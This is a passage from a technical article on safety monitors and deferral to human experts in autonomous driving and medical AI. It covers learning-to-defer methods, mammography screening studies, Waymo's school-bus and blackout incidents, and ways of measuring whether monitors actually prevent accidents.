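Regulation No. 157 requires the car to show hands and a steering wheel, and allows the manufacturer to add explanatory text. Putting the action before the explanation is sensible, particularly because the system's diagnosis may be wrong. A driver told that glare is affecting the camera might look towards the sun when the actual danger is a stationary car that the system has missed. For an urgent alert, "Brake" or "Take over" is correct in either case.

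## Deferring a decision to a remote operator or a specialist

Deferring to a remote operator or a doctor helps only if the person does better than the machine on that case and answers in time. A driver in fog has a second or two to take over. There is usually more time when a robotaxi is waiting at a junction or when software has just analyzed a hospital X-ray.

### Learning when to defer

The simplest rule is to defer whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed threshold, as in the reject option. This rule doesn't account for how accurate the person would be on that particular case. Suppose a car's model has 70% confidence that a faded sign shows a speed limit of 30. With a threshold of 80%, the car would defer to a remote operator however well the operator could read the sign. It should defer if the operator would be right 95% of the time, but if the paint is so worn that the operator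 would be right only 60% of the time, it should use the model's reading.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, turn this comparison into a training method. Their system has a classifier h, which gives an answer, and a rejector r, which decides who answers. For a case x, r(x) = 0 keeps the decision with the classifier and r(x) = 1 sends it to the expert. If y is the right answer and m is the expert's answer, the quantity to minimise is

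L(h, r) = E[ 1(h(x) ≠ y) × 1(r(x) = 0) + 1(m ≠ y) × 1(r(x) = 1) ]

Here E means the average over all cases, and 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. L is therefore the share of cases in which whoever answered was wrong. The best rule is to defer when

P(expert is right | x) ≥ P(most likely label is right | x)

A team can also include a penalty c(x) for using the expert's time. The system then defers only when the expert's chance of being right exceeds the model's by at least c(x).

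Minimising L directly is too hard computationally, so Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more class and train an ordinary network to minimise

−log s(y) − 1(m = y) × log s(defer)

where s is the network's score for each class and the scores add up to one. On a training image that the expert got wrong, only the correct label earns credit. On an image that the expert got right, the correct label and "defer" compete for it. Take an image whose most likely label has a 70% chance of being right, and which experts read correctly 90% of the time. The ideal scores are 0.7 / 1.9, or 37%, for that label and 0.9 / 1.9, or 47%, for "defer", so the system defers. Mozannar and Sontag prove that a network flexible enough to reach the minimum always makes the same choices as the best rule.

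A team could instead train the classifier alone, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and compare the two. In theory this leads to the same rule, but the classifier uses part of its limited capacity on cases that the expert will handle anyway. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases, a linear classifier, and an expert who is perfect on the larger group. If the classifier is trained alone, it fits a compromise between the groups and probably separates neither well, whereas training it together with the rejector means it can learn the smaller group properly and leave the larger one to the expert.

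The method needs records of experts' answers on similar cases, together with the right answers. A hospital may have these, but a robotaxi company would have to check its operators' past answers one by one, and would have few answers for rare errors. The method also assumes that people will do as well on deferred cases as they did in the records.

### Evidence from cancer screening

Breast screening has provided some of the largest tests, because many programmes have two radiologists read every woman's X-rays and most of those images show nothing wrong. CoDoC, an early system, learned from past cases whether to accept an AI model's reading or the clinicians'. On British mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial models.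 These results came from clinicians' recorded opinions, and Google DeepMind (2023) itself described the medical setting as "hypothetical".

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied a related design in routine use among 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software tagged 56.7% of the examinations as normal. If a radiologist dismissed an image that the software rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists assessed the remaining images without a rating from the software.

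After statistical adjustment, screening with the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. It also recalled slightly fewer women for more tests, 37.4 per 1,000 instead of 38.3. The safety net, which reverses the usual arrangement by having the software check the radiologist, appeared on 2,233 of the 260,739 examinations in the software group. Radiologists accepted its suggestion 1,077 times, and 204 of those women had cancer.

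The study wasn't randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software, although the researchers adjusted for who read the images and how the software had rated them. Radiologists still read every image, so the software never made a final decision alone. Eisemann and colleagues recalculated the results as if nobody had read the images tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software, and recalls 15.0% lower. Leaving those images unread would have missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers in the software group.

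That figure of 20 may be too low, because a "normal" tag could make a radiologist look less carefully. Among images the software rated normal, 1.3 cancers per 10,000 were found when at least one of the two radiologists could see the tag, and 2.3 per 10,000 when neither could. This is only weak evidence, because the rates are based on just 20 and 25 cancers and the two groups differed in other ways.

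*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) tested a process in which software declared low-risk examinations normal without any human reading and sent the rest to two radiologists with AI support. Radiology Business describes the process in *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. The trial compared it with standard reading by two radiologists, putting the examinations of 31,301 women through both in parallel. According to an abstract on the website of France's Institut national du cancer, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But recalls rose by 14.8%, so the trial could not show that the new process was no worse than standard reading on that measure.

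The extra cancers can't all be credited to deferral, since the radiologists also had AI support on the images they read. Both designs also sort images by the software's own assessment, much as a confidence threshold does, without comparing it with a particular radiologist's strengths. They provide good evidence that software can reduce specialists' work on easy cases, but much less evidence about how well specialists do on the hard cases that remain.

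### What people do when a machine defers to them

Tests on recorded opinions, like CoDoC's, assume that a person answers a deferred case as if no machine were involved. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, checked this with 198 people recruited online, who decided whether wildlife camera photographs contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs, all of which a model had deferred. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on half of them, and varied the message shown with each one. The last two figures in the table are calculated from the published averages.

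| What the participant was told | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the model | 58.4% |
| That the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | About 56.5% |
| Both | About 59% |

Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder when they knew the model had deferred, because they expected a difficult image. Showing participants only the prediction did more harm than good, lowering their accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on photographs the model had misread and raising it by just 5.1 on the others. People already tended to agree with the model where it was right, so a correct prediction could change fewer of their answers.

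Even with the best message, participants were right only 62% of the time, while individual volunteers who had labelled the wider photograph collection were right 96.1% of the time. The deferred photographs were deliberately chosen to be hard, but that is the kind of case a person receives after a flag. A team that judged the value of deferral by people's average accuracy would greatly overestimate it.

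Participants also did worse on the photographs that the model had misclassified. When they didn't see the model's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs it had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had misclassified, which is no better than chance. For the misclassified photographs, another camera angle would probably have been more useful than a person's judgment.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found a less welcome effect in a later experiment, reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They gave 259 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination, and each condition has its own standard treatment. Every clinician first treated three patients without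 AI. For the next six, half the clinicians saw all of a model's predictions, and the other half saw "the model defers to you" in place of each wrong one. The table covers the conditions that the model tended to get wrong.

| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld, with a message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

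Withholding the wrong predictions brought needless treatment back to its normal level, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken "the model defers" to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. The predictions still on the screen may instead have drawn their attention to the other conditions. In Bondi's experiment the model gave only one prediction per photograph, so neither could happen.

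Experience with such tools may help. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used one in their practice and by only 2 points among those who had. But the experienced group also included more physicians and more older people, and the study was too small to separate these influences. The test conditions were also more favorable to the model than real use would be in one respect, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, while a real monitor would let some wrong predictions through.

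Withholding the answer for a flagged skin lesion could still cause harm, although it looked safer than flipping the answer. If dermatologists respond to a withheld answer as these clinicians did, some will leave in place a melanoma that they would have removed without the software. A message such as "Not assessed: melanoma still possible" might prevent this, but that wording would need its own test.

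### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, so drivers in both directions had to stop. An empty Waymo robotaxi coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars went past the bus in the lane beside it.

The robotaxi then sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed. The agent answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. A car behind it followed, and there was no crash.

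This sequence comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the US. The findings may change, and the board has not determined a probable cause. It doesn't explain why the agent answered "No" or describe what the agent could see.

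Up to that answer, the car had handled the situation well by stopping and requesting an answer when its prediction was uncertain. But stopping was already safe, so only a "No", which would send the car past the bus, could change its behaviour. Asking could save a short wait at most, but it risked a mistaken "No" while children were getting on the bus.

The car also appears to have let the answer settle the matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its own cameras put the chance of active signals at 90% and that agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance is still

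(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 32%

With agents who are right 99% of the time, the chance that the bus is loading after an agent says it isn't would be 8%. The car should stay where it is if passing a loading bus is more than 11 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, and most people would put that ratio far higher. An agent's answer is strong evidence, but the system still has to account for the agent's error rate.

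#### The wider school-bus problem

*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had documented 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses by late January 2026. Waymo had finished installing a software update on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December. The car on East Oltorf Street passed the bus nearly two months after the update. Even with the update, an agent's wrong answer could make a stopped car start moving again. The NTSB's account doesn't give the number of other incidents that involved an agent.

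Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, replied that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week, that none of the incidents involved a collision, and that the company does better around school buses than human drivers do. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that he also said human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and the company refused.

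Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, disputes the comparison with human drivers and estimates that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and Peña's statement gave no rate, so neither claim is easy to check. His criticism of Waymo's response is more convincing. Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses while it worked on a fix, but as far as he knew it did neither.

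Waymo met the district in December to collect data on the buses' light patterns, according to Lung and Carlson's *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, according to a Bot Mutiny blog post, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). If so, later changes may have worked better than the first update.

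### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's remote assistance had a different problem three weeks before the Austin incident. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went out across the city.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm before they cross. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day during a power outage, but that the outage also caused a sharp rise in confirmation requests. The requests became backlogged, and some cars waited so long for answers that they added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

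Waymo's cars made nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to company data reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). That is about one long stop for every four or five dark signals crossed, if the two counts cover the same period. Video at a city hearing showed fire engines and buses stuck behind stationary robotaxis. A Waymo representative told the state regulator that the company's cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026).

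City dispatchers were best placed to tell Waymo which cars were blocking a fire engine, but the overload also kept them from getting through on the telephone line that emergency services use to get a robotaxi moved. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that they called the line 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, agrees that better planning was necessary and guesses at the details. The outage might have cut the cars' wireless connections, the cars might have rejected the operators' suggestions, or Waymo might have had a poor system for ranking and assigning requests once there were too many. Waymo's explanation supports the last guess at least in part, since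 it confirms a backlog. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so the order in which operators answered requests mattered, because helping a car at the back of a jam achieves nothing until the one in front has moved.

Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It has since begun giving its cars information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised better emergency procedures and more training for first responders. According to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologised at the March 2026 hearing and agreed with the city that it relied too much on first responders to move its cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the city's supervisors doubted Waymo's promises were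 enough.

### How quickly a queue grows

Waymo's account gives no figures for its staff or for the number of requests, but an invented example shows how fast such a system can fail. Suppose that operators can answer 600 requests an hour and that 1,500 arrive. After t hours, the number of cars waiting and the time the newest one will wait are

backlog = (1,500 − 600) × t

wait = backlog / 600

After one hour, 900 cars are waiting and the newest will wait 90 minutes. The wait passes two minutes just 80 seconds after the surge begins, so there is no time to call in extra staff. Doubling the staff would still leave a 15-minute wait after an hour. If the cars could handle 60% of the requests on their own, only 600 would reach the operators in that hour, and the original staff could keep up.

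A company might never foresee this from its normal records. Suppose the same fleet usually sends 500 requests an hour, each for its own reason, such as a delivery van or a fallen branch. By the usual formula for independent events, more than 600 requests would arrive in roughly one hour in 100,000, or about once a decade, so the staffing looks generous. The formula doesn't apply during a blackout because many requests then have the same cause. Fog, low sun, a street festival or a faulty software update could also trigger many requests at once.

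Delays can also cause more delays. A car that stops to wait for an answer blocks the cars behind it, and any robotaxis among them may need help too. The oldest requests also go out of date. An operator who receives a 40-minute-old request to cross a junction needs a new picture of it before answering.

Identifying the cause of the flags can let an operator answer many requests at once. If the company recognises that hundreds of requests come from one power cut, an operator can tell every car in the district to treat the dark traffic lights as four-way stops. Waymo's update about regional outages works on this principle. But one wrong answer then affects hundreds of cars, so an instruction to many cars deserves more checking than an answer to a single car.

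The penalty c(x) in the deferral rule should also change with the length of the queue. If a car has a 97% chance of judging a dark junction correctly and an operator has a 99% chance, asking is worthwhile only if the harm of waiting is less than 2% of the harm of a wrong decision. A ten-second wait on an empty street may meet that condition, but a ten-minute wait in front of a fire station may not. The danger of such a rule is that cars will proceed without help more often when the city is most chaotic. A company that adopts one therefore needs to set a minimum confidence below which the car never proceeds alone, however long the queue.

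### What to ask, and what to do while waiting

The Austin prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "no" could mean that the agent thought the vehicle was another kind of bus, thought the lights were off, or couldn't see any lights. Two separate questions, each with "can't tell" as an option, would have made the reply easier to interpret. Flashing lights are also dark part of the time, so an agent should see a few seconds of video rather than a single frame. It is unknown whether any of this contributed to the wrong answer in Austin.

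An operator should also know what each answer will make the car do. A message such as "If you answer No, the car will drive past" might prompt the operator to look again. When an answer would take the car out of a safe state, the car could require a second agent to agree, or wait until its own cameras show the stop arms folding away. The answer "stay where you are" needs no such check because a mistake would only delay the car. Bondi's results suggest not showing the operator the model's guess when the image is ambiguous, but they come from people looking for animals in photographs, and Bondi and colleagues doubt that the finding applies everywhere.

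Staying still was the right way to wait in Austin, where the law required the car to stop anyway, but in San Francisco it blocked junctions and traffic lanes. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, has not reached a proper minimal risk condition and arguably doesn't qualify as Level 4. For four years he has been pressing for the SAE standard to set minimum requirements for a minimal risk condition.

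A car therefore needs a plan for when nobody answers. The drone in an earlier section kept all its fallbacks available while a language model considered the options. A robotaxi can do something similar by asking for help before it enters a junction and stopping where it can still pull over. After a fixed time, perhaps 20 seconds, it should stop waiting for a reply and move to the kerb if its sensors are good enough. In a power cut, the company knows which streets are dark, so cars that haven't reached them yet can take another route and avoid having to ask.

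## Measuring whether the whole chain makes a system safer

A monitor can catch 90% of a network's errors and still prevent few accidents. The errors it misses may be the dangerous ones, the error type classifier may mislabel the ones it catches, or the brakes may act too late. The response can also cause accidents. Detector scores only measure how well errors are flagged, so a safety claim requires measuring what happens to the vehicle and the people around it.

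Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for this. They give each run one score for safety and another for progress on the mission, then compare the system without its monitor, the system with it, and an ideal system whose perception is always right:

safety gained = average of (safety with monitor − safety without it)

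hazard remaining = average of (safety with perfect perception − safety with monitor)

availability lost = average of (progress without monitor − progress with it)

Safety gained and hazard remaining always add up to the total hazard of the unmonitored system. Safety gained can be negative if the reactions do more harm than the errors they were meant to prevent.

### Ten invented runs

Suppose a simulated car makes the same ten trips twice, once without a monitor and once with one. A trip scores 1 for safety if there is no collision, 0.6 if another car hits it from behind, and 0 if the car hits a pedestrian. Progress is the share of the trip completed. Every stop or collision happens halfway through the trip.

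| Run | What happens | Safety without → with | Progress without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Vision correct, no flag | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| 5 | False alarm; the car stops on an empty street | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0.5 |
| 6 | False alarm; the car brakes hard and is hit from behind | 1 → 0.6 | 1 → 0.5 |
| 7 | Missed pedestrian; flagged, typed correctly, stops in time | 0 → 1 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
| 8 | Missed pedestrian; flagged, but typed as a phantom | 0 → 0 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
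| 9 | Missed pedestrian; flagged and typed correctly, but too late | 0 → 0 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
| 10 | Missed pedestrian; no flag | 0 → 0 | 0.5 → 0.5 |

The safety scores add up to 6 without the monitor, 6.6 with it and 10 with perfect perception. Safety gained is therefore 0.6 / 10 = 0.06, and hazard remaining is 3.4 / 10 = 0.34. Progress falls from 8 to 7, so availability lost is 0.10.

The system as a whole removed only 15% of the hazard (0.06 out of 0.40), even though the detector caught three of the four errors. Either identifying the error type correctly in run 8 or catching the error in run 10 would have raised safety gained to 0.16. A team that looked only at detector scores would work on run 10 and miss the problem in run 8.

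The result also depends on the 0.6. If a rear-end collision counted as badly as hitting a pedestrian, safety gained would be zero.

### Running the same scenarios twice

Ferreira and colleagues describe the basic experiment, which is to replay each scenario with and without the monitor and count both the misbehaviour it avoided and the unnecessary interventions. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) was an early step in this direction and judged a monitor by whether it could predict that the car would misbehave.

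Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations in which a pedestrian steps out between parked cars while smoke, sun flare, noise or another fault spoils the camera image. Their monitor checks the image's contrast and looks for detection boxes that appear implausibly suddenly. Any flag stops the car. They scored the same monitor in two ways:

| | Safety gained | Hazard remaining | Availability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
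| Scored by detection errors caught | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Scored by accidents prevented | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removes three-quarters of the hazard with little effect on availability when hazard is measured by errors, but when it is measured by accidents, the monitor removes half the hazard and prevents 80% of the driving. The safety figure for accidents is rough because the 15% of runs that ended in an accident were only about eight runs, and the monitor prevented about four of those accidents. The loss of availability is much less likely to be due to chance.

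The availability figures differ so much because a single false alarm ended the trip. Each run lasted 220 frames, so a monitor that raised false alarms on just 1% of frames, independently of one another, would stop 89% of the runs before the end. A car that could set off again would lose much less availability than the test suggests. The test also overstates the monitor's safety benefit, because the simulated car stopped instantly, which no real car can do.

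Their drone experiment shows how a rejection can itself be dangerous. A drone making an emergency landing picks the safest-looking spot, and the monitor can veto it. If no spot is left, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard as measured by the unsafe spots it rejected, but 34% as measured by where the drone would actually land, because vetoing a good spot sometimes left only worse ones. On some images, the monitor reduced safety.

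Dario and colleagues applied the same measures to their runway detector, which was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. Using all three of their monitors together cut that to 10.5%, but rejected another 31.1% of images on which the detector had been right. The monitor that checks the network's internals rejected 1.7 correctly handled images for each error it caught. Adding the checks on operating conditions and unfamiliar images caught more errors, but rejected 4.3 correctly handled images for each extra one. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for a safety-critical system.

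These results come from counting images, without flying any landings. The unfamiliar-image monitor left no hazard on heavily blurred or noisy images because it rejected all of them. Rejecting every image is safe only if the aircraft can do without its runway detector.

#### Braking on a predicted collision

A newer experiment by Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, uses a monitor to trigger braking. The monitor checks UniAD, a network that turns camera images directly into a planned path. One version uses only UniAD's internal signals, and a fuller version also uses UniAD's predicted positions of other road users relative to the car. When the predicted risk passes a threshold, the car brakes to a standstill and stays there.

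They ran 1,000 simulated trips per version, all built around an imminent collision:

| Scenario | Collisions, no monitor | Signals only | Signals and positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 36.6% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Vehicle from the side | 70.0% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Oncoming vehicle | 85.2% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| Average | 63.9% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

This very crude reaction produced a large improvement. The fuller monitor was clearly the better detector overall, yet it prevented fewer of the head-on collisions. Stopping is a poor response to an oncoming car, so some of those collisions probably needed a different manoeuvre rather than better detection.

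Every scenario was dangerous, so the experiment could not measure the harm of unnecessary braking. Xiong and colleagues tested for false alarms separately, on recordings of ordinary driving. With a threshold that gave one false alarm every two minutes, the fuller monitor caught 34% to 54% of the episodes in which the planned path would have led to a collision, depending on the planner. With one false alarm every 30 seconds, it caught 71% to 84%. They had only 50 minutes of test recordings, too little to measure a rate such as one false alarm an hour, and they don't claim that the system is ready for the road.

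Suppose an ordinary car meets a situation like the simulated ones once in 1,000 hours. Over that time, braking would prevent about 0.4 collisions. With a false alarm every two minutes, the car would also stop needlessly 30,000 times, or about 75,000 times for each collision prevented. This calculation is rough, because the once-in-1,000-hours figure is invented and the two tests used different thresholds. But even if such situations were 100 times more common, the needless stops would have to be almost harmless for the monitor to be worth having.

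### Which errors cause collisions

Researchers can compare different kinds of error by deliberately putting them into a car's perception. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) inserted errors at the point where perception results pass to the driving software. Their simulated car had to cross a junction with no traffic lights, through a stream of five cars that had right of way. It predicted when the junction would be free and adjusted its speed to arrive in a gap.

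The team made 8,695 runs without injected errors and 9,661 with them. The collision rates in the table are approximations calculated from the published odds and standard errors, which imply about 112 collisions in the runs without injected errors.

| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to none | Runs with a collision | Loss of distance to the nearest car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.3% | (8.62 m on average) |
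| Missed object | 5.20 | 6.3% | 1.42 m |
| Blind region in the field of view | 4.92 | 6.0% | 1.85 m |
| Scene rotated to one side | 2.52 | 3.2% | 1.72 m |
| Phantom object | 2.23 | 2.8% | 1.60 m |
| Delayed information | 1.81 | 2.3% | 1.11 m |
| Wrong distances to the junction | 1.46 (not significant) | 1.9% | 1.52 m |

At this junction, if both errors were equally common, a monitor that eliminated missed objects would prevent about five collisions per 100 affected runs, while one that eliminated phantom objects would prevent about 1.5. Two monitors with identical detection scores could therefore differ more than threefold in the collisions they prevent.

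Missed objects caused the most collisions but ranked only fifth for lost distance. Near misses are often measured instead of collisions because they are much more common, but ranking errors by near misses here would have put the most dangerous one near the bottom of the list.

The effect of an error also depended on its direction and on which car it involved. Rotating the scene 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by seven, while rotating it to the left had no clear effect. Hiding or inventing the first car in the stream multiplied the odds by six, but doing the same with the third car cut them to a quarter. Nascimento and colleagues attribute these differences to the layout of the junction and the timing of the traffic. The ranking of error types could easily change on a motorway, and the study used deliberately simple driving software, so the individual numbers shouldn't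 be applied to other cars.

Persistent errors raised the odds of a collision more than intermittent ones did, with odds ratios of 3.86 and 2.34. Collisions did not clearly increase when errors had a 1% or 5% chance of occurring, but at 50% the odds of a collision were 8.53 times as high. These results support a policy that tolerates an isolated flag more readily than a run of them, at least where the car still has room to stop.

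#### Checking only the errors that matter

If some errors do much more harm than others, a monitor can save effort by ignoring the less harmful ones. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor designed to find position errors of about 1 metre and speed errors of about 3 metres per second. A 1-metre error is enough to put a car in the wrong lane or a pedestrian on the wrong side of the kerb. Three metres per second is roughly the difference between a standing pedestrian and a moving one.

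The monitor divides the ground into a grid and marks the cells where lidar pulses hit something. If a marked cell lies outside every reported object, perception has probably missed something or put it in the wrong place. The smallest position error that this check is guaranteed to find is

√2 × (cell size + safety margin) + uncertainty about the object's edge

With invented values of 0.2 metres for the cell, 0.2 for the margin and 0.3 for the edge, the result is 0.87 metres, just inside the target. Halving the cell size would make the check finer, but there is little point if smaller errors rarely change what the car should do.

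A separate check tests whether an object's reported motion is physically possible. A car that seems to gain 3 metres per second in a tenth of a second would be accelerating at about three times the acceleration due to gravity, so the reported speed is probably wrong. Both checks are simple enough to run on the certified, fairly slow processors that carmakers use for safety functions.

The hard part is deciding what counts as safety-critical. Buerkle and colleagues treat phantom objects as a matter of comfort, and accept that their grid is worse at noticing when objects are reported too close, because such errors make the car more cautious. The injection study suggests that this caution can put the car in the way of real traffic. Phantoms more than doubled the odds of a collision, even though the only other traffic was crossing the junction and no car was following that could hit the car from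 behind. The phantom probably made the car aim for the wrong gap.

### What needless braking does on real roads

The largest set of reports on needless braking comes from the Tesla inquiry that NHTSA closed on 29 June 2026 (NHTSA, 2026; Reuters, 2 July 2026). It covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022 that slowed unexpectedly with cruise control, Autopilot or FSD engaged.

The agency had received 1,182 complaints from owners. Adding Tesla's own records and removing duplicates brought the total to 25,900, or about one for every 27 cars. None involved a crash or an injury. Typically, the car lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. The driver then pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. Reported incidents fell to 45 in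 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA cited a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

The absence of crashes is plausible because the braking was mild. When a car loses 15 mph over two seconds, the gap to the car behind shrinks by about 7 metres, even if the driver behind does nothing. A two-second gap at 70 mph is 63 metres, so only a driver following very closely would risk a collision, much as Oboril and colleagues calculated for phantoms on German motorways.

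Harder braking has a worse record. NHTSA opened an inquiry into Honda's automatic emergency braking after 278 complaints that CR-Vs and Accords had braked with nothing ahead, sometimes with large drops in speed. Six of the complaints alleged a collision with minor injuries. By April 2024, NHTSA (2024) had counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may relate to the defect. According to NHTSA, another inquiry, into about 295,000 Honda Insights and Passports, had 475 reports and three alleged crashes when its engineering analysis began.

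The Tesla inquiry excluded automatic emergency braking, so the contrast is partly between easing off and braking hard. The makers' records and the reasons people complain may also differ, so the comparison is imperfect. It still supports gentle slowing as the first response to a doubtful flag, provided the car has room to slow down.

Zero crashes in 25,900 reports is reassuring, but by the 3/n rule it excludes only crash rates above about 1 in 8,600, and only if the reports are a fair sample. The true rate is probably lower, because a collision is more likely to be reported than a harmless slowdown. But at 75,000 needless stops for each collision prevented, a rate of 1 in 8,600 would mean nearly nine new collisions for every one avoided. A full stop is also riskier than losing 15 mph.

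A stopped car can harm people several streets away. Waymo's stationary robotaxis, for example, delayed fire engines in San Francisco. A simulation that ends when the car stops does not count this harm.

### Why road data can't settle the question

Public records contain the failures of a reaction policy and almost none of its successes, because crashes get reported but nobody files a report when a car slows and the pedestrian crosses safely. The number of Tesla complaints also rose with publicity, including a recall and the opening of the inquiry itself, so it partly reflects news coverage.

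Crash records seldom identify the perception error either. Nascimento and colleagues examined the crash reports that US makers of automated and assisted-driving systems filed between 2021 and 2025. The type of road was listed as "unknown" in 21.6% of the 6,320 reports with an entry for it. Records that often lack even the type of road are unlikely to show whether the car failed to detect an object or detected one that wasn't there. It took two outside investigations to establish that for Cruise's collision.

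The reports also omit how far the cars drove and how often their monitors raised a flag, so readers can't calculate a rate from them. They have no comparison group either. Cars with a new monitor usually also have newer cameras and newer driving software, and may drive in different places. If they crash less, the monitor may account for all, some or none of the reduction.

A fleet operator could fill some of these gaps by logging every flag, the diagnosis, the reaction and the sensor data for the next few seconds, then having people check a random sample of these events, including uneventful ones. It could also replay the logged events in a simulator with the reaction switched off to estimate what the reaction prevented. The accuracy of that estimate would depend on how realistically the simulated road users behave.

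### Does typing the error improve the outcome?

To find out whether diagnosis helps, an experiment needs the same car, the same scenarios and the same error detector in three versions: no reaction, one fixed reaction to every flag, and a reaction chosen by error type. *AutoAgent0* comes fairly close. Its authors added safety layers one at a time to a driving model called SparseDriveV2, on simulated routes with unusual hazards:

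| Version | Collisions per route | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| Rule-based check of each planned path, with a cautious fallback | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| The same, after correcting missed and phantom objects | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| The same, plus a choice of recovery manoeuvres | 0.145 | 83.4% |
| The same, with perfect knowledge of the scene | 0.110 | 90.3% |

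The check and its fallback prevented most of the collisions without diagnosing the error. Correcting missed and phantom objects then roughly halved the remaining collisions and let the car finish more routes, which the fallback alone did not. This is the best evidence here that identifying the error in a perception output improves the response. However, the corrected version also had extra detectors for pedestrians and obstacles, so part of the gain comes from better detection rather than from identifying errors.

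The recovery manoeuvres are harder to judge. They led to 9.4 more successes and 9.5 more collisions per 100 routes. Whether that is an improvement depends on how severe the collisions were, and many people would prefer the version without the manoeuvres, which sometimes gets stuck.

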